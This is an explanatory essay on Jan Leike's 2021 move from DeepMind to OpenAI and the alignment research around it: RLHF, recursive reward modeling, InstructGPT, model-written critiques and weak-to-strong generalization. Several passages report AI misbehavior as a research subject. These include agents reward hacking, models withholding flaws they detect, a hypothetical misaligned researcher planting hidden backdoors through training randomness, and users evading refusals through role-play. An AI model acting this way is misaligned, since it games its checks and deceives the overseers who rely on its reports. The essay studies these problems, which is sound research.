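# Jan Leike's 2021 move from DeepMind to OpenAI and the alignment work that followed

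## Leike's work at DeepMind and OpenAI's position in early 2021

Jan Leike is a machine learning researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people it serves intend. After about four years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, he moved in early 2021 to OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the GPT series of language models, where he led the alignment team. From July 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, ran Superalignment, a project to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. Leike resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff.

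Leike began in theory, with a doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to act well in any computable environment. His homepage lists the thesis as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, he said one of its results was that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because everything depends on the abstract computer used to define it. After a six-month fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he went to DeepMind, where he turned to experiments and came to lead the agent alignment team. According to the podcast AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback and recursive reward modeling during his four years there;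 he continued both at OpenAI.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Few people could write a formula for a good summary, but most can tell which of two summaries is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a training signal, in three steps:

1. The system produces two outputs for the same input, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons.
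2. The developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It takes in an output and returns a single number, the score.
3. The developers train the original system (the "policy", in the field's vocabulary) by trial and error to produce outputs that score well.

They can then collect comparisons of the improved system's outputs and go round again.

The second step needs a loss, a number that is large when the reward model predicts badly and that training makes smaller. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, averaged the following quantity over all their comparisons:

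loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference between scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives one summary 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose the first summary 73% of the time. If a person chooses the first, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If they choose the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training changes the scores more. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between them.

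A known risk in the third step is that a policy trained to score well may drift toward outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the reward model is unreliable. With language models, developers therefore subtract the penalty β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) from the score. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to output y for input x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

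### The 2017 experiments on robots and games

Leike's best-known early work on RLHF was a joint project of DeepMind and OpenAI. According to *Paul Christiano*, a biography on the website of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Christiano led the research while at OpenAI. Leike was one of three DeepMind authors. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari video games. A person watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the comparison used the clip's total. The researchers withheld the task's true score from the agents to measure how well the learned reward replaced it.

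On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. The seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat standard training on the score because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The researchers also tried simulated feedback, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true score. This roughly matched standard training in BeamRider and Pong but never did in Breakout or Space Invaders. Small differences deserve little weight, since each human-feedback result came from a single training run and one of the researchers supplied the feedback on two of the robotics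 tasks.

The researchers got a more telling result on a task with no built-in score. They used 900 human comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. Nobody had to program a definition of a backflip or demonstrate one.

The experiments also showed that the reward model captured only part of the goal when the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout the agent's training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent's behavior changes.

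### The 2018 research agenda

Comparing clips works only if a person can see which outcome is better, and nobody can judge a corporate network or a long stretch of machine code from a two-second clip. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out a research agenda for such cases. They defined the "agent alignment problem" as how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". They restricted it to one agent and one user, and left to others the questions of whose preferences should count and how to weigh them against each other. They also wanted a solution to be economical, so that an aligned agent would not cost more or perform worse than an unaligned one. Alignment researchers call any such added cost or loss of performance the alignment tax.

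The agenda assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, much as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Leike and colleagues conceded that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but argued that it holds if the user also asks for an explanation.

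They expected five difficulties and discussed ten approaches to them, some of which appear here:

| Challenge | What could go wrong | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | People cannot afford to label enough examples | Learn from existing video and text; ask only about cases where the reward model is uncertain |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model misjudges situations unlike its training data | Gather feedback throughout training; hand unfamiliar cases to a person |
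| Reward hacking | The agent finds loopholes that earn a high score | Gather feedback throughout training; train other agents to search for the loopholes |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are too costly to make even once | Have the agent plan ahead with a model of its environment; block certain actions outright |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right but the agent still behaves wrongly | Train on deliberately difficult cases; improve uncertainty estimates |

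Leike and colleagues called reward hacking "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They reproduced an Atari result from earlier work in which Leike had taken part. In that experiment, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model climbed while its real game score collapsed.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposed recursive reward modeling for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Developers train an assistant, A₁, on a task that people can judge. A₁ then helps people judge the outputs of A₂ as it learns a harder task, A₂ helps them judge A₃, and so on. One of the paper's examples is an agent that learns to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every piece of feedback would be far too slow, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace character development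 and assess the flow of the prose. The human judge uses the assistants' reports to score the book. Each assistant's job is narrower than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants by ordinary reward modeling.

The argument for the scheme relies on an analogy with computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take known algorithms exponential time, while checking a proposed trip is quick. If most useful work is like that, each assistant has an easier job than the agent it helps to judge, and the chain can keep growing. The analogy makes the second assumption plausible but doesn't test it on novels or research papers, and the 2018 paper contains no experiment with the recursive procedure. Leike and colleagues identified two ways the scheme might fail. The human judge might leave something out when splitting the evaluation into parts,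 and the new agent could then handle the unchecked aspect in any way at all. Small errors in A₁ might also become larger ones in A₂, and Leike and colleagues left open whether such errors would accumulate or die out.

They also warned readers not to assume that carrying out the agenda would achieve alignment, though they saw "substantial reason for optimism". Their other main example was an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, with a second agent as its reviewer. In a passage on alternatives, they suggested that agents trained to imitate people could serve as research assistants for other alignment work. The idea of using AI to do alignment research therefore already had a minor role in Leike's published work more than two years before he changed employers.

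### What OpenAI had in place

The 2018 agenda was close to OpenAI's thinking. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification, a method proposed by Christiano and others at OpenAI for building strong AI systems from people working with weaker ones. OpenAI had also begun to move RLHF from games to text, in two projects that did not involve Leike.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, using people's choices of the best of four outputs. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid style, 5,000 comparisons were enough for raters to prefer the trained model to the original 86% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred its summaries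 of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summary 55% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, so raters rewarded them and the model learned to copy, which the researchers had not intended.

Stiennon and colleagues tried to close that gap a year later. They trained their raters closely and collected the comparisons in large batches. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models were built like GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained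 only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

Reward hacking occurred here too. As the researchers optimized harder against an early reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's judgments. For tasks too hard for people to evaluate, Stiennon and colleagues suggested training AI systems to help with the evaluation, which was also the idea behind recursive reward modeling. Leike was therefore joining a company that had already shown that RLHF worked on language, but neither he nor OpenAI had shown that it could work on tasks people needed help to evaluate.

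By early 2021, OpenAI had stronger models, as well as customers. It had introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon afterwards began selling access to its models as its first commercial product.

OpenAI was also losing people who had built this line of work. Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, had co-written the 2017 paper and both language-model papers. On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project with less emphasis on products. The company wished them well and called safety a company-wide priority. The project became Anthropic, founded in 2021. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former head of super AI alignment Jan Leike joins Anthropic*, the group had objected to OpenAI's more commercial focus after Microsoft became involved in 2019.

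Christiano left OpenAI separately at the end of January 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center to work on theory. He had run the team behind the summarization work and, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017.

Leike arrived at about the same time to lead the alignment team. He can fairly be called Christiano's successor in the sense that he did the work next, but it is less clear that OpenAI formally appointed him as one. Neither METR's biography of Christiano nor MATS's *Jan Leike*, a short profile from a training program for alignment researchers, mentions a handover.

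## What Leike has said about the move and his change of view

Leike has explained his move to OpenAI mostly in later statements, from 2023 and 2024. The interviews he gave while at DeepMind are a useful check on these statements, because he did not yet have a move to justify.

### Interviews at DeepMind

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, asked Leike about his work soon after he joined DeepMind. He described the backflip experiment as a "small step" towards letting people without technical training tell a machine, such as a household robot, what they want. He also named problems that it left open, such as how an agent can explore without causing damage. DeepMind and OpenAI were already working on follow-up projects, and he wanted the two to work "more closely together". This shows that the two groups had good relations, but it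 doesn't show that he planned to change employers.

By December 2019 Leike had a firmer view of where alignment researchers should work. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said they should be "part of the projects" that build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most of what people can do. He expected alignment to depend on the whole training procedure and did not think developers could add safety at the end. He thought only people with detailed knowledge of the technology could influence that procedure.

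Leike said that OpenAI concentrated on language models and systems that answer questions, while he wanted to align agents that take a series of actions in the world. He said recursive reward modeling was "basically only in the idea stage", partly because a good test was hard to find. The task had to be too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for existing AI to do. He considered chess, where an assistant could color the threatened squares so that a beginner could recognize checkmate. But machines already played chess well, so success would not have been impressive.

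### Reasons given for joining OpenAI

Leike does not appear to have published a full explanation of the move at the time. On September 29, 2021, the Towards Data Science podcast released an hour-long interview with him about alignment at OpenAI. Its chapter list runs from his background to hiring at OpenAI, with no chapter on the move.

The reasons Leike has given on record came after the move. In July 2023 he told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that "part of the reason for being at OpenAI" was that he could work closely with its other teams. He said that if his methods helped align the company's next model, he would know they were useful. In another long interview at about the same time, with Wiblin, he himself raised the objection that a company that wants to release a model has different incentives from a researcher who wants to be sure it is aligned. He answered that AI companies were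 still among the best places for the work because they had the money and a reason to spend it on alignment, and because their researchers could study new models early, as his team had done with GPT-4. Quartz reported that when he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI "would be the best place in the world to do this research".

These reasons fit what he said in 2019, so he probably did not invent them afterwards. But they explain why he chose a leading AI company better than why he left one for another, because he could also work close to the people building AGI at DeepMind. OpenAI's work on language models may have attracted him, since by 2022 he considered them easier to align than the agents he had expected in his DeepMind years. This is an inference, as he has not given that reason himself.

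Leike was also recruiting in 2023, which gave him a reason to make the project sound promising. He ended the AXRP interview by inviting listeners to apply for jobs, and told Wiblin's audience that one of his research teams needed a manager. The interviews are therefore good evidence of what he was willing to defend in public in 2023, but weaker evidence of what he thought in early 2021. His less flattering remarks deserve more weight, such as when he told Filan that his team had tried hard to use GPT-4 for alignment research and that it was "just not very useful".

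### The smaller goal of 2022

At DeepMind, Leike looked for methods that would work for AGI "and beyond", and he hoped that recursive reward modeling would solve every problem of getting an agent to pursue the right goal. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he wrote that he had pictured a single, permanent solution "until the rise of LLMs", or large language models. He now thought people needed only a "minimal viable product", software companies' term for the simplest version of a product worth releasing. He meant an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as human experts at alignment research and aligned well enough for people to trust its work. He wrote that recursive reward modeling would not work indefinitely, but that it only had to work long enough to supervise that research.

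Leike still did not think RLHF was enough. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, which he co-wrote in August 2022, described it as a building block that would not suffice for AGI, because a model might learn to tell its human judges what they want to hear.

### The grounds for optimism in July 2023

When Filan asked why he was so optimistic, Leike gave five reasons, much the same as those in his 2022 post:

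1. The evidence so far was better than he had expected. Language models arrive with a great deal of knowledge about what people value, and people can tell them what to do in ordinary words. RLHF had also worked better than he expected, first on games and then on language models.
2. Researchers could measure progress. They could change a method and see whether people preferred the results, or whether they found more of the flaws in a piece of work.
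3. The goal was more modest. People had to align a system roughly as capable as themselves, not one far smarter.
4. Judging alignment research is easier than doing it.
5. Language models would become good enough to help. Much of alignment research consists of reading text and producing more text, which suits them.

The first reason rests partly on Leike's memory of his early doubts. He told Wiblin that when he began the 2017 project, he thought RLHF would more likely than not fail to work well in the time available. He had grounds for doubt, since researchers then found it hard to train one neural network against another, and reinforcement learning was unstable too. If he remembers correctly, RLHF's later success was a real surprise. It is less clear how much we can infer from that success about AI smarter than people. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* compares current systems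 to a game's "easy mode", where losing would be a bad sign but winning would not guarantee success at a harder level.

When Filan and Wiblin each raised the point, Leike accepted that knowing what people value is also different from acting on it. He compared the danger to a "really competent sociopath" who knows exactly what others want and ignores it. Language models had made it easier to explain human values to a machine, but the harder problem of getting the machine to act on them remained.

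Leike also told Filan that he saw an 85% chance that some version of the plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. His estimate the year before had been about 60%. Filan had mentioned a play-money prediction market where the project's odds were 15%, but those odds were for success within four years, while Leike's estimate had no deadline and allowed the plan to change.

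Leike's confidence rose from odds of 1.5 to 1 to about 5.7 to 1. To justify that increase, he would need new evidence that is nearly four times as likely if the plan works as if it fails. He did not say what that evidence was, and he had already counted the main RLHF results in his 2022 post. The figures are better read as a report of growing confidence than as the result of a calculation.

When Wiblin asked for the probability of a very bad outcome, Leike said he did not find the question useful, then agreed that his answer would probably lie between 10% and 90%. That range is compatible with his 85% estimate, which was not the probability that AI would turn out well. People could misuse an aligned system, and another developer could build an unaligned one.

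### A shift on generalization

Between the 2022 post and the 2023 interviews, Leike changed his view of generalization, or how a model behaves on tasks unlike those in its training.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wanted to avoid relying on generalization to new kinds of task, which he compared to "flying blind". He preferred to have people keep checking samples of everything a system does, with AI assistance, even after release. People who check a random sample of the system's work can estimate how often the rest goes wrong, because the rest is the same kind of work. Checking only the easy tasks would not give them that assurance about the hard ones.

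By July 2023 his project had a team studying the problem he had hoped to avoid. Collin Burns, a researcher at OpenAI, led the work, and Leike said that Sutskever had also been pressing the question. The team labeled problems "easy" if a small model could solve them, and looked for ways to make a larger model do well on the rest. Leike gave AXRP two examples of why it was not obvious whether this would work. OpenAI had trained one model to follow instructions using almost entirely English data, and it also followed instructions in German, though it sometimes wrote the requested summary in English. Training ChatGPT to refuse to help with crimes had carried over less well, because users could get around it by asking the model to play a role.

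Leike had changed his mind more about what to study than about what to trust. He proposed training one model by generalization and another by AI-assisted human judgment, then using each method to check the model trained by the other. He said "we haven't actually proven this out" about using generalization to find out what a model really believes.

### The argument for a minimal viable product

Leike's argument for building an automated alignment researcher can be put as five premises and a conclusion:

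1. People may be unable to work out on their own how to align superintelligence.
2. They can align a system that does alignment research about as well as the best human experts.
3. With help from AI, they can judge such research more easily than they can do it.
4. Developers can run many copies of the system, so alignment research will speed up enough to keep pace with other AI research.
5. Each system can help to align a somewhat more capable successor.

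Therefore, people can reach an aligned superintelligence without first knowing how to align one.

In support of the second premise, Leike pointed out that the system could work without internet access, long-term goals or a lasting memory. Because it would not have to compete with commercial products, it could also be slow and expensive, so a high alignment tax would matter less. But he also noted that the system's research would shape later AI systems, which would give it a way to gain power if it were misaligned.

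The fifth premise is harder to satisfy than it seems. Suppose it takes five generations to get from the first automated researcher to superintelligence, and each has a 95% chance of aligning the next. If the chances are independent, all five succeed only 77% of the time. An overall chance of 85% would require about 97% at each step. Catching and repairing failures might improve the odds, but a hidden failure could spread to every later generation. The 2018 agenda had left the same question open for recursive reward modeling.

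Most of the dispute is about the third premise, that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike's examples in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* ranged from mathematical puzzles to smartphones, which are far easier to compare than to build. He also gave counterexamples. Buyers need laboratory equipment to tell whether a nutritional supplement works, and it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is genuine.

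Leike's closest comparison to alignment research was NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He estimated that writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. Leike called this "incredibly high", but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 63% of the time. The reviewers did better than chance, though their agreement does not show that their decisions were right.

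The same estimates limit how much time people could save. Someone who stopped writing papers and only reviewed them could review about 80 in the time it takes to write one. Leike talked to Filan about gains of up to a thousandfold if AI did 99.9% of the work. For that, AI would have to do most of the reviewing as well.

Reviewers also usually assume authors are honest. Leike acknowledged that work designed to deceive could be much harder to judge. A malicious system might plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know of the trick would miss it. Reviewers who feared a program was dangerous could not safely run it to see what it did, and might find it easier to rewrite it themselves.

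In forum comments on the plan, Leike discussed a strong version of the claim, that people can reject every bad alignment proposal on their own. It would be fine if they also rejected some good ones, because AI could always produce more. Leike thought this version was probably false, but he defended a weaker one, that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at producing them. The third premise therefore depends on the AI assistants being honest, which is part of what the plan is supposed to achieve.

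### Objections and Leike's replies

Some critics think any system able to do alignment research would already be too dangerous to run. Leike associated this view with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for theoretical work on alignment. They argue that good research requires planning towards a goal, and that a system that can plan well could also plan to gain power. Leike replied that developers could divide research into small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment for a finished paper. A system that finds mathematical proofs would also help, and a simple program could check its results.

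Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project. Leike answered that developers could describe the wider goal in the prompt and have people rate each suggestion immediately, so that training would not reward the system for outcomes years away. His answer makes it plausible that AI can do much of the research safely, but it is less convincing if AI does 99.9% of the research, because the system would then help decide what to work on. Leike had written that setting priorities was the part he would "least like to entrust" to a model whose alignment was in doubt.

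Another worry is that people will reward research that only looks good. Filan asked whether assistants might learn to write criticism that merely sounds right, and then help people train more assistants with the same fault. Leike called this a "really important, valid concern" and proposed two ways to test for it. Researchers can plant flaws in good work and count how many of the flaws people find with an assistant's help. They can also train a model to deceive them about something harmless, such as running a command that does nothing, and see whether their checks catch it. Failing such a test would show that the checks do not work, but passing would be weaker evidence that they do, because a more capable system might deceive people in ways the testers had not thought of.

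Experts also disagree about what good alignment research is, which makes it hard to train a system to do such research. Leike took the disagreement as a sign that the problem was hard and the field young. He told Filan that paying experts to label examples would not solve this, because there are few of them, their time is expensive and they may be wrong. Tests with planted flaws avoid some of the difficulty, since people only have to agree that the version with the flaw is worse, but these tests cannot show whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

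Leike also replied more generally that if people cannot recognize good alignment research, they cannot make use of good work by human researchers either. This is a fair point about honest mistakes but a weaker one about deception, because people have more experience judging whether to trust human colleagues than AI systems.

Finally, a system that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, and might speed up the progress that alignment has to keep pace with. Leike thought that developers would automate AI research anyway, and argued that alignment would gain more from automation because fewer people worked on it. Whether he is right depends on whether automation multiplies each researcher's output or adds the same amount of labor to both fields. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 10,000 on making AI more capable. If automation makes everyone ten times as productive,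 alignment still gets one hour of work for every hundred spent on capabilities. If it adds the equivalent of 10,000 researchers to each field, alignment gets about one hour for every two. The second outcome would require companies to give alignment research a far larger share of computing power than its share of staff.

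## What the experiments at OpenAI showed

Leike's optimism rested partly on experiments that he and his colleagues ran at OpenAI, three of which are especially relevant to his plan. InstructGPT (2022) used RLHF to make language models follow instructions. Another 2022 study tested whether model-written criticism helps people find flaws. The third, in 2023, tested whether a strong model can learn from a less capable supervisor.

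### InstructGPT

GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of text from the internet, not to do what a user asks. When researchers asked it what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice answers and did not pick one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to correct this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their aim, a model that acts on the user's intentions, came from Leike's 2018 agenda. Nine of the paper's 20 authors are marked as primary, including the two team leads, Leike and Ryan Lowe.

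The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose people who were good at recognizing sensitive content and who tended to agree with the researchers' own rankings. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Training had three stages:

1. **Demonstrations.** Labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers had also written most of the prompts.
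2. **Comparisons.** Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers who were trying out earlier versions. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, and training adjusted it to score well on the reward model. This stage needed no new human labels.

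In the third stage, training maximized this quantity:

objective = average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of [log π(t)]

The first average, taken over customer prompts x and the model's answers y, is the reward model's score minus the usual drift penalty, where π₀ is now the model after imitating the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so if training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, the penalty lowers its score by about 0.14. They added the second average, which is taken over passages t from GPT-3's original training text and rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary writing well. Its weight, γ, was 27.8.

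Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A second group of labelers, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences. The demonstrations explain some of this improvement, since a model trained only to imitate them did better than GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. But labelers preferred the full InstructGPT to that model about 73% of the time.

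In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called the gain over a model 100 times larger "absolutely wild" and wrote that a fivefold gain would already have amazed him. He was also encouraged that it had taken only about 50,000 comparisons. That is roughly the number of prompts for which labelers ranked answers, including those set aside for validation, but there were about ten times as many pairs of answers.

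The small model was better than GPT-3 at following people's requests, which OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to do. It probably did not contain more knowledge than GPT-3.

The results on truthfulness were more modest. When a task required the model to use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the paper's introduction reports truthful and informative answers "about twice as often", but its results section describes the improvement as small but significant. The second description is safer because, according to the acknowledgments, two colleagues noticed that the automatic version of the test overstated the gains. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, and offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

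InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. It was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. They had told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

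RLHF also lowered performance on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, an effect known as an alignment tax. Adding the original training text to the objective reversed most of the decline, and the model overtook GPT-3 on one test of common sense, but it remained behind on translation and two reading tests. A stronger drift penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

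Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing, and reinforcement learning took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is the computing a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations per second.) Together, the two stages added less than 2% to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days used in GPT-3's original training.

InstructGPT is good evidence that RLHF can make a model much more useful at low cost, at least according to the people who judge it. Those people were a small group following OpenAI's instructions, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They judged stories, summaries and answers that they could read and understand, so their preferences do not show whether RLHF works on tasks that people cannot judge. The evidence for the carry-over to other languages that Leike later cited, and for a similar one to code, comes from hand-picked prompts, and the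 researchers did not measure how often either happened.

### Criticism written by models

Recursive reward modeling needs assistants that help people notice what they would otherwise miss. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested a simple kind of assistant, a language model that writes criticisms. Leike is the last of the paper's seven authors, and the first three contributed equally.

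The models learned from human examples to answer questions about a passage and to criticize the answers. In one case, the answer placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model criticized it because the setting was a video game. In the main experiment, labelers listed as many flaws as they could find in such answers. Some worked alone, while others saw eight model-written criticisms that they could accept, edit or ignore. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws and gave the model's own answers lower ratings, an average of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

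To check whether labelers were simply accepting bad criticisms, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading answers and record the flaw they had planted in each. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% with help. The people who wrote the misleading answers judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labelers had help and 73% when they did not, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest. In the main experiment, though, the largest increase was in the number of minor flaws found.

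A model is less useful as an assistant if it can detect a flaw but does not report it. To measure this gap, the researchers took two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing the better one:

- **Detection.** The model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate.
- **Criticism.** The model wrote a criticism of each answer, a person judged how serious it was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious criticism.

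If detection picks better answers than criticism does, the model has information about their quality that its criticisms leave out. Detection did better on the summarization task, by about the same margin for small and large models. It also did better on a logic puzzle, but criticism did better on addition and on a reading test. Unreported flaws may not explain the whole summarization gap. For example, a model might recognize a labeler's writing style and predict that this person's answers tend to be poor.

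Leike thought the gap was "surprisingly small", and wrote that his team had since struggled to find a clear example of it in simple tasks or code. It still worried him that the gap did not shrink as models grew. In a talk the following February, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described the benefit of the criticisms as still fairly subtle. He most wanted listeners to remember the test with planted flaws, which he credited to Saunders. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself. Leike agreed that such signs could be hard to remove.

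The study shows that AI can help people more thoroughly check work they could also check alone. Labelers needed at most about ten minutes for each answer, and Saunders and colleagues warned that the result might not hold on harder tasks.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Criticism is meant to make the supervisor better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studied what happens when the supervisor remains weak. Leike and Sutskever are the only two of its 12 authors not marked as primary.

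Nobody could yet run the experiment with people supervising a superhuman model, so a small language model took the place of the people and a larger one took the place of the superhuman model. The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model, the "student", on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what the student could achieve. They measured the student's success by the performance gap recovered:

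performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 0.6 of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of the gap.

There is a reason to expect more than copying. A large model may already have learned what makes an answer right, so that even flawed labels are enough to show it which task to do. The students did nearly always outperform their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

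| Task | Gap recovered with weak labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Using a chain of models, each somewhat larger than the one that taught it |
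| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on the text of the conversations first: 10 to 20 percentage points more |

The last task is the most important for Leike's plan because it is the reward modeling step of RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that "naive RLHF will likely scale poorly to superhuman models without additional work". They measured only how accurately the student predicted preferences. They did not train another model to score well with the student as its reward model, which is when reward hacking appeared in earlier experiments, so even a better result would not have shown whether reward hacking would occur.

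The chain of chess models is a small test of Leike's idea that each AI system could help align a more capable successor. Chaining models worked for chess, but in early trials it helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all on reward modeling.

The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem in two ways. The large models had not been trained to imitate small models, whereas a future model trained on human writing could be very good at imitating human mistakes. Their training text also probably included examples of people doing similar tasks. There might be no such examples for a superhuman model's most important abilities, which could make those abilities harder to bring out.

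Later theoretical work supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and to the training objective. According to its analysis, the method works better when the supervisor's confidence matches its accuracy and when training stops before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues had seen such errors build up. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the training data.

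### The dispute over RLHF

By 2023 RLHF had become the main way to prepare language models for release, and critics had raised concerns about its limits and effects. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) separated problems that better methods might solve from those that would require something other than RLHF. David Krueger, who had worked with Leike on the 2018 agenda, was a co-author.

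The first group includes careless or unrepresentative labelers and judges who cannot see enough. In one experiment, a simulated robotic hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for it, because the two movements looked the same on a flat screen. The second group includes the difficulty of judging hard tasks even with plenty of time, and the fact that RLHF rewards whatever people approve of, including confident wrong answers. Casper and colleagues wanted developers to add other safeguards alongside RLHF rather than abandon it.

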